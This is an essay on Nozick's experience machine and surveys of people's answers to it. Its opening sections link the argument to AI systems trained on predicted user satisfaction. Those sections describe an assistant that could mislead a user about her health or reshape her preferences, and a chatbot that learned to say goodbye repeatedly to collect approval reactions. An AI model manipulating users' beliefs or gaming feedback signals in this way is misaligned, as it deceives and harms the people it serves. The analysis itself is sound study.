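# The Experience Machine Objection and AI Incentives to Manipulate Satisfaction

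## The experience machine and systems that maximize satisfaction

The experience machine is an imaginary device that gives a person any experience they want while they are unknowingly cut off from reality. In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) used it to ask whether anything matters to people besides how their lives feel from the inside. Most people say they would refuse to plug in, and philosophers have long treated this refusal as an objection to the view that only experience makes a life go well.

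Companies now measure the success of some software partly by how satisfied its users seem. Video platforms rank clips by how highly they predict a viewer will rate them, and developers train chatbots on users' reactions. Such a system can score higher by doing the user some good or by changing what the user perceives, believes or wants. In the second case, the user can be satisfied without the things that normally produce satisfaction.

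### Nozick's two versions

In the 1974 version, neuropsychologists stimulate the brain of a person floating in a tank, so that the person thinks and feels that they are writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. Customers who doubt their imagination can pick from a library of experiences that businesses have compiled by researching other people's lives. Customers choose two years of experiences at a time, then leave the tank for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years.

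Nozick returned to the machine in 1989, in *The Examined Life*. His sample experiences are grander (writing a great poem, bringing about world peace, loving someone and being loved in return), and users can program a day, a week, a year or the rest of their lives. But he asks readers only whether they would enter for life.

In 1974, Nozick already asked about plugging into the machine "for life," with a break after each two-year program. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore oversimplifies slightly when it gives the main difference between his 1974 and 1989 versions as two years in the tank versus a lifetime. But the breaks do affect how people answer. Some survey respondents rejected the 1974 machine because coming out every two years would be depressing, a reason unrelated to the value of reality. The 1989 wording avoids this problem by removing the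 breaks.

Several stipulations do similar work, each by taking away a reason for refusing that has nothing to do with the question.

- The machine works. In 1974 Nozick tells readers to ignore the problem of who would service it, and in 1989 "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy" provide it.
- Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after other people.
- The user does not know. Inside the 1974 tank it all seems to be actually happening, and in 1989 the user also forgets having entered, so that no pleasure spoils at the thought that a machine produced it. An optional random device can even supply uncertainty.
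- The few moments of distress between deciding and plugging in do not count, because a lifetime of bliss would outweigh them.

In the 1989 text, Nozick also narrows the question to whether life on the machine would be the very best life, or tie for best. He is not asking whether it would be better than a life of torture, since almost anyone would choose the machine over that. He sets aside whether anyone could build the machine, whether you could know that you are not already in it, and whether its contents might count as a real world of their own.

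### Theories of what makes a life go well

The experience machine is a test for theories of well-being. Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is useful as a means or morally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts these theories into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. Hedonism is itself a type of mental state theory.

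On a mental state theory, how well a person's life goes depends only on their experiences. Something that never affects their consciousness can be neither good nor bad for them. Winning a Nobel Prize can improve their life, but only through the experiences it brings, such as pleasure.

Hedonism about well-being ("hedonism" from here on) is the mental state theory that only pleasure and pain count, so the best life has the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern advocate, measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity. Hedonism is a claim about what is good for people, and someone can hold it without believing that people always pursue pleasure.

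According to a desire-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are fulfilled, whether or not they know it. Someone on the machine who wants to write a great novel has not written one, so that desire stays unfulfilled however vivid the experience of writing is. A version of the theory that requires only that people believe their desires are fulfilled is a mental state theory.

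According to objective list theories, some things are good for a person in ways that don't consist in pleasure or in getting what the person wants. Knowledge and friendship are common examples. Pleasure can also be on the list, but it can't be the only item.

The word "satisfaction" can mean different things under these theories. A desire is satisfied when the world matches it, whereas a person is satisfied when they feel or judge that things are going well. Software companies collect evidence of the feeling or judgment because that is what users can report.

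### How a system comes to maximize predicted satisfaction

Developers collect a signal of approval, fit a model that predicts the signal, and then adjust the system so that its outputs receive higher predictions.

The signal may be something a user does in passing, such as clicking on a video. YouTube at first relied on clicks, but found by 2011 that people often clicked on videos without watching them, and added watch time in 2012. People also stay up late watching videos they later regret, so the company began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. YouTube counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". In chatbots, the signal may be a thumbs-up, a heart, or a paid rater's judgment of which of two answers is better.

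Most users never rate anything, so platforms have to predict their satisfaction. On Facebook Reels, a feed of short videos, a random share of viewers are asked to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), engineers reduce the answers to two classes and train a model to output the probability that a given user is satisfied with a given video. The predictions are far from perfect, with an accuracy of 71.5%, up from 59.5% under the older rule of thumb. But they cover every pairing of user and video, including the great majority that no survey will reach.

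A model that scores outputs in this way is a reward model, and its score is the system's prediction of satisfaction. When the data are comparisons instead of single ratings, developers commonly assume that the probability that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They then look for the scores that best fit the raters' choices.

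A recommender can use the score directly. Reels, for example, gives a modest ranking boost to videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low one. With a language model, developers use the score to change the model itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely. A system's policy is the rule by which it picks its output in each situation, and this training pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highly.

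Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, carried out all three steps on Meta's own chatbot. Users could press on a message and leave a heart, a "Love Reaction", which they did for about one message in a thousand. The team labeled a million responses by whether they had received a heart, and trained a reward model to estimate

$$P(\text{Love} \mid \text{conversation so far},\ \text{response}).$$

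They then had a larger language model write four responses to each prompt and updated the model on the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version trained hardest on hearts received 28% more hearts than the version not trained on them, or about 1.28 per thousand messages instead of 1.

"Maximize" is a simplification, because these systems weigh satisfaction against other goals. Han and colleagues gave hearts a weight of at most 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness as judged by expert annotators and 0.3 for safety. YouTube's help pages list "Maximize long-term viewer satisfaction" as one of its algorithm's two goals, but the company overrides satisfaction signals on some subjects. YouTube acknowledges on its blog that a person may report being very satisfied by videos claiming that the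 Earth is flat, and it demotes such videos anyway. The interesting question is what behavior a satisfaction score encourages when it is one influence among several.

### Four ways the score can rise

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who is worried about her health. She asks her AI assistant to help her become healthier and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But its developers have trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and in training, soothing her worries led to more satisfaction than continually urging her to eat well. So the assistant soothes her and goes along with her requests for fast food. In the end she really is satisfied, though the Alice who made the original request might be horrified.

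"Soothing" can mean different things, which are worth distinguishing. Suppose Alice rates the assistant after each conversation and her ratings rise over six months.

She may rate the assistant highly because something she cares about has improved. It helped her plan meals and talked her into seeing a doctor, and she is now healthier.

Alternatively, Alice's perceptions or beliefs may have changed while her health did not. The assistant emphasizes her good readings, skips the bad ones and tells her there is nothing to worry about. She wants to be healthy as much as she ever did, but now wrongly thinks that she is.

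A third possibility is that her preferences changed. After months of conversations in which eating well was described as a joyless chore, she cares less about her health and more about enjoying her dinner. She need not be wrong about any fact, and she still knows what her readings are, but they bother her less.

Finally, the rating may have risen without any change in Alice's health, her beliefs about it or her wishes. Perhaps people tend to tap the heart when a conversation ends warmly, and the assistant has started ending conversations warmly.

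Han and colleagues observed something very close to this last case. In their data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. After training, the share of responses with the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version trained hardest on hearts, which sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish. The word itself explains little of the 28% gain in hearts, because if an extra 2% of messages earn hearts at double the usual rate, the total rises by about 2%. A wider habit of closing conversations may explain more, since the retrained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. The more cheerful tone that the team noticed may also explain more. The team did not measure whether users were better off.

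A heart or a star does not show which of the four changes produced it, so training rewards all of them alike unless developers add another signal that tells them apart. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) uses the term "feedback tampering" for cases in which a system manipulates the user into giving feedback that raises its reward but does the user no good. Such cases can arise from false beliefs, altered preferences or a mere rise in ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) points out that they are more likely because a user may approve of an answer at once and experience its bad effects only much later. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of training on immediate preferences when people bring chatbots their relationships and hard decisions, where what a person wants to hear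 often differs from what serves them best.

Of the four, only the change in perceptions and beliefs resembles the experience machine. The person in the tank still wants to write a great novel and falsely believes they are writing one, just as Alice still wants to be healthy and falsely believes she is. The likeness depends on the belief being false. If Alice's worry had been groundless, an assistant that talked her out of it would have been telling her the truth. The cases also differ in that the machine replaces all of a person's experience with their advance consent, whereas the assistant distorts only Alice's beliefs about her health and does so without asking her.

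A change in preferences is different, because Alice's new desires may really be fulfilled. Carroll and colleagues combine preferences, beliefs and emotions into a single variable, the user's "cognitive state", which suits their mathematics. It is better to treat them separately when comparing these systems with the experience machine.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Whether Alice's false calm is worth less to her than real calm is a philosophical question that no measurement of users can settle. Surveys show how many people share the intuition that the experience machine argument starts from, and whether they keep it when researchers change the wording.

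The remaining evidence is about what systems do. Formal models let researchers prove what a system that perfectly maximized a given objective would do to the user, under the model's assumptions. In simulations, a trained recommender interacts with artificial users whose preferences shift by known rules, so researchers can calculate exactly how far it moved them, though only for users who follow those rules. Training experiments test whether a real language model, rewarded for approval, learns the behavior that the objective favors.

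None of that involves a change in a human user. To study such changes, researchers need randomized trials, which can show whether people who use a system come to believe, want or do something different from people assigned to a stated alternative, at least during the trial. Researchers observe deployed systems to learn whether these effects occur in ordinary use among millions of people. Those people mostly chose for themselves what to use and how much, so their choices are hard to separate from the system's influence.

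## The argument against locating all value in experience

Nozick thinks people have good reasons to refuse the machine even under his stipulations, and that these reasons show they care about more than how their lives feel. His readers disagree about whether the reasons also show that how well a life goes depends on more than experience. Feldman (2011), in *What We Learn from the Experience Machine*, suggests that the four-paragraph passage from 1974 may work as a kind of Rorschach test, since different readers find different arguments in it.

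### Nozick's reasons for refusing

Nozick first argues that people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Someone who dreams of writing a great novel wants there to be a novel that they wrote. In some cases, he thinks, people want the experience only because they want to do the thing. He asks why they want to do it, but doesn't answer.

People also want to be a certain sort of person. Nozick says of someone who has floated in the tank for years that "there's no way he is," meaning that there is no fact about whether he is courageous, kind or witty. Such a person may have had the experience of running into a burning house, but has never faced a fire. Nozick therefore calls plugging in "a kind of suicide."

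Nozick's third reason is that the machine limits people to a world no deeper than one people can construct. Many want to stay open to contact with a deeper reality. He thinks this explains why people argue so intensely about psychoactive drugs, which some see as small experience machines and others as a way to reach that reality. This reason will persuade fewer readers than the other two, since it depends on believing that a deeper reality may exist.

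Nozick then asks whether other machines could supply what the experience machine lacks. A "transformation machine" would turn people into the sort of person they wanted to be, and a "result machine" would produce in the world any result they would have produced. With both, someone who wanted to be brave and write a novel would be brave, and the novel would exist. Nozick still finds the machines disturbing because they would be living people's lives for them. He suggests that perhaps people want to live their own lives, in contact with reality.

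In 1974 Nozick used the experience machine to make a point about animals. He argued that until someone works out what matters to people besides experience, and shows that it doesn't apply to animals, nobody can reasonably claim that only animals' felt experiences limit what we may do to them. Feldman therefore doubts that the passage is about well-being. It never mentions welfare, and is phrased almost entirely in terms of what "matters to us."

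Nozick is more direct in the 1989 text, where he says that few of us would wish our children a life of great satisfactions that all depended on deceptions they would never detect. In his example, critics only pretend to admire the grown child's work, his spouse is having affairs, and his children secretly detest him. He feels pleasure because he thinks he is loved, but he wants that belief to be true.

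Nozick doesn't object to every use of the machine. A short stay might teach people something, or give them pleasures that are acceptable in limited doses. He would find the machine less objectionable if everyone floated in the same tank and shared one illusion, but he would still object to it.

### From what people prefer to what is good for them

Many philosophers have read the thought experiment as a deductive argument against hedonism:

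1. The vast majority of reasonable people value contact with reality as well as pleasure, since they would refuse a machine life that felt better than their own.
2. If the vast majority of reasonable people value something, it is good for people in itself.
3. If hedonism is true, only pleasure is good for people in itself.
4. Therefore, hedonism is false.

Premise 2 is the problem because it moves from what people value to what is good for them. Buscicchi's entry on the experience machine in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of wealth. Most people value it, but it doesn't follow that someone who doesn't care about it is making a mistake.

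Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, explains that the step is easy to miss because the word "matters" has two senses. Rain may matter to me because I hope for a dry afternoon, which only means that I care about it. When someone says that philosophy is all that matters in life, they may mean that a life goes well only through philosophy. Nozick observes that people care about more than how their lives feel, infers that more than feeling matters, and concludes that there is more to a good life than happiness. The argument looks valid only if "matters" changes meaning partway through.

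One way Silverstein considers for a defender of Nozick to close the gap is to adopt a desire-satisfaction theory, on which contact with reality is good for anyone who wants it. But hedonists reject that theory, so a defender who relied on it would be assuming what they set out to prove. Nozick wouldn't accept this defense either, since he wrote in 1989 that connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it is important.

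The defender could instead treat desires as evidence, and say that whatever nearly everyone wants for its own sake must be good for them. Silverstein replies by imagining that tobacco companies add a chemical to cigarettes that makes nearly everyone crave them. People don't enjoy smoking, yet they neglect the rest of their lives and turn down a cure because all they want is another cigarette. Nearly everyone now wants smoking for its own sake, but it doesn't seem to be good for them.

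The example of the smokers supports the claim that even universal desires can mislead. But it gives little reason to think that the missing ingredient must be pleasure, since the smokers have also given up their friends, their work and everything else they might have cared about. Silverstein is also relying on a judgment about a bizarre imaginary world, and he later tells readers not to trust such judgments when they think about the machine.

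Bramble (2016), in a survey article also titled *The Experience Machine*, offers a shorter argument that doesn't mention preferences:

1. Plugging in would not be best for a person.
2. If hedonism is true, plugging in would be best for a person.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

This argument is valid. On Bramble's reading, Nozick's question whether we would plug in is meant only to get us to see that plugging in wouldn't be best for us. Nozick gives no argument for that claim and expects readers to find it obvious. Most do, including some who are sympathetic to hedonism. A hedonist who wants to reject the argument has to explain why a claim that so many readers find obvious is false.

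Alternatively, a hedonist can deny that hedonism favors the machine. Feldman has proposed a "truth-adjusted" hedonism, on which a pleasure adds more to a person's well-being when what the person is pleased about is true. Machine pleasures would then count for less. But two people with identical experiences could have different levels of well-being, so this view, though still called hedonism, is no longer a mental state theory and concedes most of Nozick's point.

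### An inference to the best explanation

The stronger version of the argument treats preferences as an observation to be explained, not as proof of anything about value, and relies on the best explanation for them. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out this version, which Weijers had developed with Vanessa Schouten in 2013. The argument contains two inferences.

When researchers tell people to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people say they prefer reality to the experience machine, even though the machine would feel much better. According to the argument, the best explanation is that they value reality for its own sake, and the best explanation for why they value it this way is that contact with reality is good for people in itself. If so, it is reasonable to believe that hedonism is false.

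The wealth example does not defeat this argument. Most people could care about something worthless in itself, but we would then expect a special explanation, and wealth has one, since money buys other things. The argument's weakness is that it depends on there being no equally good explanation of why people care about reality.

People may refuse the experience machine for reasons other than caring about reality for its own sake. They may fear that the machine will break, or prefer whatever life they already have. Researchers can test these explanations with surveys that change the question. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, argues that people's answers are calculations about pay-offs and trade-offs, not direct intuitions about what is valuable. He also cites a related point from Feldman and Barber that even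 if hedonism were true, people who believed it was false would still refuse the machine. If that is why they refuse, their refusal is evidence of what they believe about well-being, but not further evidence that they're right.

According to other rival explanations, people do care about reality for its own sake, but they could come to do so even if it had no value in itself.

### Hedonist explanations of the refusal

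Silverstein gives the most detailed explanation of this kind, using a theory of desire from the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. We come to want things more when they make us happy and less when they make us unhappy. After enough repetition, we want the things that made us happy for their own sake. Silverstein might take up philosophy because he enjoys it, and later keep doing it for a while even when he doesn't.

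He combines this with what the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the paradox of hedonism. People who think only about their own happiness tend to be less happy than people who care about their friends or their work. So we learn from experience to care about other things, and even to value them more than happiness. We also learn to avoid deception, which almost always ends in suffering. When we consider the experience machine, we therefore already have a strong desire to stay in touch with reality. The machine is a rare case in which acting on that desire would make us less happy.

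Buscicchi objects that Silverstein's argument depends on psychological hedonism, the view that people only ever pursue pleasure, and that people's refusal to enter the machine is a counterexample to that view. But Silverstein's claim is about where desires come from, and he allows that people want things other than pleasure, even when that means less pleasure. He adds in a note that happiness need only be a large part of the source of their desires.

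His account would explain the refusal equally well whether or not contact with reality is good in itself, as a rival explanation must. Bramble finds it incomplete because a person's desire for contact with reality may explain why they would refuse the machine, but not why a stranger's life on the machine seems worse for the stranger. Bramble also doubts that he has this desire, yet still finds it obvious that plugging in wouldn't be best.

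Silverstein goes further and argues that if all our desires trace back to happiness, the best explanation is that happiness alone is good in itself. This is much less convincing. Happiness might shape our desires simply because that is how people learn. He also draws a conclusion about value from facts about desire, which he criticized Nozick for doing.

Bramble summarizes an evolutionary explanation of why we value honesty and accomplishment from Roger Crisp, another philosopher sympathetic to hedonism. Early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive, and those who valued accomplishment hunted better and won food and esteem. Their descendants would value both even if neither were good in itself. But evolution presumably also shaped our enjoyment of food and our dislike of injury. A hedonist who uses this argument has to explain why it doesn't equally undermine the judgment that pleasure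 is good.

The same problem affects a more general reply by Hewitt (2009). As Buscicchi reports it, Hewitt argues that thought experiments draw out judgments we make before reflecting, and that reflection may never reveal where these judgments came from. On this view, we can't assume that they track what is valuable. That is a reason to be cautious about every intuition, including the ones that make hedonism attractive. The argument counts against Nozick in particular only if there is evidence that something specific distorts our judgment of the machine.

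Silverstein also suggests that we may be responding to something other than well-being when we judge a life on the machine. Such a life might be ugly, or waste human abilities, and still go well for the person living it. He agrees that Nozick's stipulations deal with our duties to others, but sees no way to remove these other values from the case. Nozick's example of the deceived children helps a little against this objection, because parents who would hate such a life for their child seem to be thinking of the child's own good, not of how admirable the life would look.

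### Two lives that feel the same

Some philosophers have redesigned the thought experiment so that nobody has to choose whether to plug in. Buscicchi credits Crisp (2006) with an early version. One life is pleasant, full and freely chosen, and includes a great novel, scientific discoveries, courage and love. The other feels exactly the same from beginning to end, but takes place on an experience machine. Eden Lin (2016), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, builds an argument on this comparison:

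1. The real life is higher in well-being than the machine life.
2. If hedonism is true, the real life is not higher in well-being than the machine life.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

The redesign avoids status quo bias, the tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it is the current one. Nozick asks readers who believe they live in reality to leave it, so this bias could push them toward refusing. Lin's comparison doesn't ask readers to leave anything, because both lives are complete and neither is the reader's own. It also removes the fear of a breakdown, since the machine life has already gone exactly as well, from the inside, as the real one.

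Shelly Kagan's example of the deceived businessman has the same structure as the experience machine. Two businessmen die believing they had loving families, thriving companies and the respect of their communities. One was right, but the other's wife was unfaithful, his children and neighbors were using him, and his partner had stolen so much that the business was about to fail. Their experiences were the same, so a hedonist must say their lives went equally well for them.

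Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2014) argue that our moral judgments distort how we assess comparisons like Crisp's. The real novelist and scientist contributes to the world, while the person on the machine contributes nothing. We may notice that the real life is morally better and mistakenly conclude that it is better for the person who lives it.

That is plausible for Crisp's pair, because the real life contains so many achievements, but less plausible for the businessmen. The deceived man really did support his family and serve his community, and people exploited him because he was useful. Yet his life seems to have gone worse for him. Moral feelings might still affect our judgment in another way, since we may be angry at the people who deceived him. But that anger seems to depend partly on the thought that they harmed him, which the hedonist denies.

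### The freebie reply

Weijers and Nicholls have a different objection, which is that reality is a "freebie" in Lin's comparison. The real life has everything the machine life has, plus contact with reality, so you should choose it just to be safe unless you are completely certain that contact with reality has no value.

In their example, both lives score 7 out of 10 for experiences, but the real life scores 9 out of 10 for reality and the machine life scores 1. Suppose you are 99% confident in hedonism, and that if hedonism is false, a point of reality is worth as much as a point of experience. The real life then has an expected advantage of 1% of 8 points, or 0.08 points. This advantage is tiny, but the machine life has none to offset it. So even someone nearly certain of hedonism should prefer the real life, and the preference is almost no evidence about whether hedonism is true.

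They point out that the same test would count against hedonism's rivals. Suppose two people's desires are equally fulfilled, but one is happy throughout life and the other is miserable. Even a firm believer in the desire-satisfaction theory should choose the happy life, yet nobody would think that choice refutes the theory.

The reply is strongest against a survey that asks people which life they would choose. Lin's premise, however, is that the real life is higher in well-being. A hedonist who is 99% confident in hedonism would choose the real life as a precaution, but would also say that the two lives are almost certainly equally good for the person living them. Weijers and Nicholls treat choosing a life and intuitively valuing it more as equivalent in most cases. If they're wrong about that, someone who simply sees that the deceived businessman was worse off still has evidence against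 hedonism.

A better test would make reality cost something. Let $q$ be your confidence in hedonism, $v$ the value of contact with reality if hedonism is false, and $g$ the extra pleasure on the machine. The expected advantage of the real life is

$$(1-q)v-g.$$

When the machine offers no extra pleasure ($g = 0$), real life is the better choice for anyone less than certain that only experience matters. With $v$ at 8 points and $q$ at 95%, real life is better only while the machine offers less than 0.4 points of extra pleasure. Caution alone therefore doesn't explain why someone would still prefer reality when the machine offers 2 extra points.

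Nozick's original machine passes this test because it offers far more pleasure than ordinary life, but people's judgments about it are prone to status quo bias. Weijers and Nicholls propose combining the advantages of the two designs. People would rate, from 1 to 10, how good two strangers' lives were for the strangers themselves. One stranger spent a whole life on the machine and had very positive experiences, and the other spent a whole life in reality and had slightly positive ones. Weijers and Nicholls say it would be reasonable to believe that hedonism is false unless the vast majority of acceptable answers favored the machine life.

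### Lewis and correction by later experience

In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), published well before Nozick proposed his machine, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis defended an unusually careful version of the view that value lies in experience. He also explained how people can be wrong about what is good. Eric Dayton describes the theory in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Clarence Irving Lewis (1883—1964)*.

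Lewis thought that only experiences can be valuable for their own sake, and that objects are good because of the experiences they make possible. In his view, when we call a thing good, we predict the satisfaction it can yield, and we can be wrong.

- "This feels comfortable" reports a present experience. It predicts nothing, so there is nothing to check.
- "If I lie here tonight, I will be comfortable" predicts the result of an action. One night settles it.
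- "This is a good mattress" implies indefinitely many predictions, about next month as well as tonight. Each good night makes it more probable, but none proves it, and a sore back in March may count against it.

A judgment about a whole life also can't be settled permanently. Lewis holds that each moment of a life gets part of its significance from the others, as a note does in a piece of music, so a life isn't a sum of separate moments. Because no moment contains the whole, people have to judge their lives through memory and imagination. Carter concludes in *C. I. Lewis and the immediacy of intrinsic value* that a life a person once found good may take on different value-qualities when they look back on it.

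This gives Lewis an answer to one familiar problem for hedonism. Kraut (2024) describes an oyster that feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure, but lives for thousands of years. If well-being is just total pleasure, the oyster eventually has more well-being than a human with the best life of normal length. Lewis can deny this because, on his view, adding up moments is the wrong way to judge a life. But this answer doesn't help him with the experience machine, which can supply a life with as rich a shape as anyone likes.

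Lewis can probably at least say that the person on the machine is mistaken. The user's belief "I have written a great novel" implies that anyone who looked for the book outside the tank could find it. They couldn't, so the belief is false even if nobody ever looks. It is harder for the user to discover the mistake, because the machine controls the experiences that would reveal it. If the user tries to reread the novel, the machine supplies one. In Nozick's 1974 version, users could look for the book during their breaks from the tank, but the 1989 version has no breaks.

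A less powerful system can defeat the test by discouraging people from checking or by changing what they find when they do. Alice's assistant, which soothes her worries about her health, might do either. If it persuades her that she doesn't need to see a doctor, she never has the experience that would correct her. If she asks it to explain her latest readings and it mentions only the good ones, she has checked and still got the wrong answer.

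Her doctor could still discover the mistake, because the assistant doesn't control what the doctor sees. Alice might discover it herself when she develops symptoms, though by then it may be too late to do much about them. So later experience can correct a false belief when that experience comes from somewhere the system doesn't control. Asking Alice six months later how satisfied she is will reveal a regret she has come to feel by herself, like the regret people feel after staying up too late watching videos, but not a false belief that the assistant has maintained the whole time.

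Lewis therefore has a reason to object to the assistant even though he places all intrinsic value in experience, because Alice's calm now may lead to much worse experiences later. A hedonist can object for the same reason. They disagree with Nozick only if the illusion never fails and Alice never suffers from an illness. In that case, Lewis could still say that her belief was false, but not that its falsity made her life worse in itself. Nozick would say that it did, and nothing Alice experiences could show which of them is right.

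## Surveys of whether people would choose the machine

The best-explanation argument against hedonism depends on the vast majority of people preferring reality to the machine, as Nozick assumed his readers would. Philosophers have since surveyed students, online workers and one another, and most people refuse Nozick's original machine. But far fewer refuse when researchers change details that seem unrelated to the value of reality.

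### Refusing for oneself, accepting for a stranger

In August 2012, Dan Weijers, a philosopher at Victoria University of Wellington, surveyed students in four first-year classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Each student read one of seven stories, ticked an answer and briefly explained it. *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014) reports that 66 of the 79 students who read Nozick's 1974 story (84%) preferred reality. The philosophy and marketing students' answers did not differ significantly.

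Some respondents refused for reasons that Nozick's stipulations rule out. According to Buscicchi's encyclopedia entry, 34% of those who refused showed "imaginative resistance", which means they rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break. Another 10% showed "overactive imagination", which means they added something to it. Buscicchi doubts this second figure because it includes people who found the machine "scary or unnatural", and its artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing. Discarding all of these answers and keeping all 13 acceptances would still leave about 37 refusals out of 50, so misreadings don't explain most of the refusals.

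Weijers then tried to write a fairer story. A stranger named Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in reality and half on an experience machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened on the machine, and nearly all his least enjoyable ones in reality. He must now choose one for the rest of his life, and he will forget having chosen. In the story, readers have also tried a machine themselves and found it vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life. Weijers told them to assume that machines always work, to ignore the effects on Boris's family and on society, and to say what is best for Boris himself.

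About 55% chose the machine for him. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) gives the sample as 82 students, but Weijers's notes give 77, which fits the exact figure of 54.5% (42 of 77). With a sample this small, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the true majority could be on either side.

In the conference slides *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) divides the roughly 40-point rise in acceptance into three steps. He measured each step by comparing groups that had read successive versions of the story.

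- Removing irrelevant features, while still asking readers about their own lives, added 16 points.
- Asking about a stranger instead of the reader added 12 points.
- Giving the stranger a past split evenly between the machine and reality, so that neither was the status quo, added another 12 points.

Only the last step directly targets status quo bias, but asking about a stranger may reduce it too, since people are less attached to a stranger's circumstances than to their own. In an earlier set of slides, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers tentatively estimated the bias at 25%.

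The division is rough because Weijers made the changes in only one order, and each might have had a larger or smaller effect if he had made it first. The last step also does more than balance the status quo. Readers learn that nearly all of Boris's worst experiences happened in reality, which gives them a reason to expect that reality will go badly for him. Even someone who cares a great deal about reality could recommend the machine to Boris for that reason alone.

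### People who learn they are already on the machine

People show status quo bias in ordinary choices. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) describes studies in which researchers rewarded students at random with either a mug or a chocolate bar, then offered to swap it for the other. If students had taken the reward they liked better, about half would have swapped, but only about 10% did. In another study, two groups of electricity customers with different services chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Around 60% preferred the one the researchers had labeled as their current service, and only 6% wanted the other group's service.

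If people refuse the experience machine because they already live in reality, they should also hesitate to leave a machine they already live on. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 on undergraduates who had never studied philosophy, with about 24 students for each version of a story. In the story, a stranger comes to the door and tells the student that their whole life has been a simulation. The McConnell Center's *a response to experience machine* (2022) quotes wording in which the stranger apologizes for connecting the wrong person. The student can stay connected and forget the conversation, or go back to real life.

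De Brigard varied what students were told about that real life. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when told nothing about it, 13% when told they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when told they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

Later writers tend to quote the 13% figure, but it comes only from the prison version, where it represents three of 24 students. Buscicchi presents it as the general result for people who imagine they are already on a machine. It is weak evidence about status quo bias, because staying on the machine also meant staying out of prison. Nozick had already set aside comparisons with a life that bad.

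The Monaco version is much more informative because the life outside the machine is both real and presumably very pleasant, which would seem to give both a hedonist and an admirer of Nozick reason to leave. Half the students said they would stay. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they have been living, whether or not it is virtual.

He also ran a version that added only that the student's real life was nothing like the life experienced so far. The share who stayed on the machine rose from 46% to 59%, as one would expect if people dislike the change itself. The groups were so small, though, that the rise amounts to about three students.

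De Brigard never gave his students Nozick's original story, so any difference between his percentages and the 84% who refused in Weijers's survey could come from the change in the story, differences between the respondents, or both. Rowland adds that reversing the story doesn't remove status quo bias, because the machine becomes the status quo and the bias favors staying on it. De Brigard's results suggest that attachment to a present life affects people's answers, but the results don't show how people would answer without that attachment.

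### Bias or attachment to particular people

Basil Smith (2011) thinks it may be reasonable for people to stay on the machine. Someone who leaves loses particular people and places, and De Brigard's students would have lost everyone they had ever known. In one of his own surveys, Smith stressed that leaving meant starting life over, and 71% chose to stay. In another story, reality contains an exact copy of everyone and everything the person knew on the machine, so leaving would change nothing in their experience.

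In Weijers's story "Trip to Reality", you learn at a conference that you live on a machine, and that nearly all your friends and family are on machines too or don't exist. Weijers says that dramatically more people choose the machine here than in Nozick's story, though he bases this on his experience of presenting the two cases, not on a survey. He attributes the difference to status quo bias. But people may choose the machine to return to those they love, which doesn't look like an irrational preference for things to stay the same.

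He later tested how much these relationships matter, using American workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The first group of 140 considered a permanent life on a machine, free of illness and vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life. The machine would simulate improved versions of their favorite people, but they would never again meet anyone real. In this group, 42% accepted. A second group of 101 read the same offer, but were also told that all their friends and family had already moved onto machines and could no longer be reached. In this group, 68% accepted.

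A good part of the refusal therefore seems to be about particular people. Weijers concludes that reality matters less than relationships and that Nozick was wrong to give it supreme importance. But someone who wants their real friends when perfect imitations are available cares about more than experience. The first group could have had the experience of friendship on the machine, and most of them turned it down. The result is stronger evidence against the idea that people value contact with reality in general than it is for a mental state theory.

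In Weijers's first group, people were more likely to accept if they were interested in virtual reality, disliked ambiguity and disagreement, or had recently felt depressed. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of interest in virtual reality reduced the odds of refusing by more than a third. The link with depression makes sense, because someone whose real life feels bad has more to gain. However, Weijers tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests. In the second group, neither depression nor interest in virtual reality predicted the answer.

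### Small samples and imaginary choices

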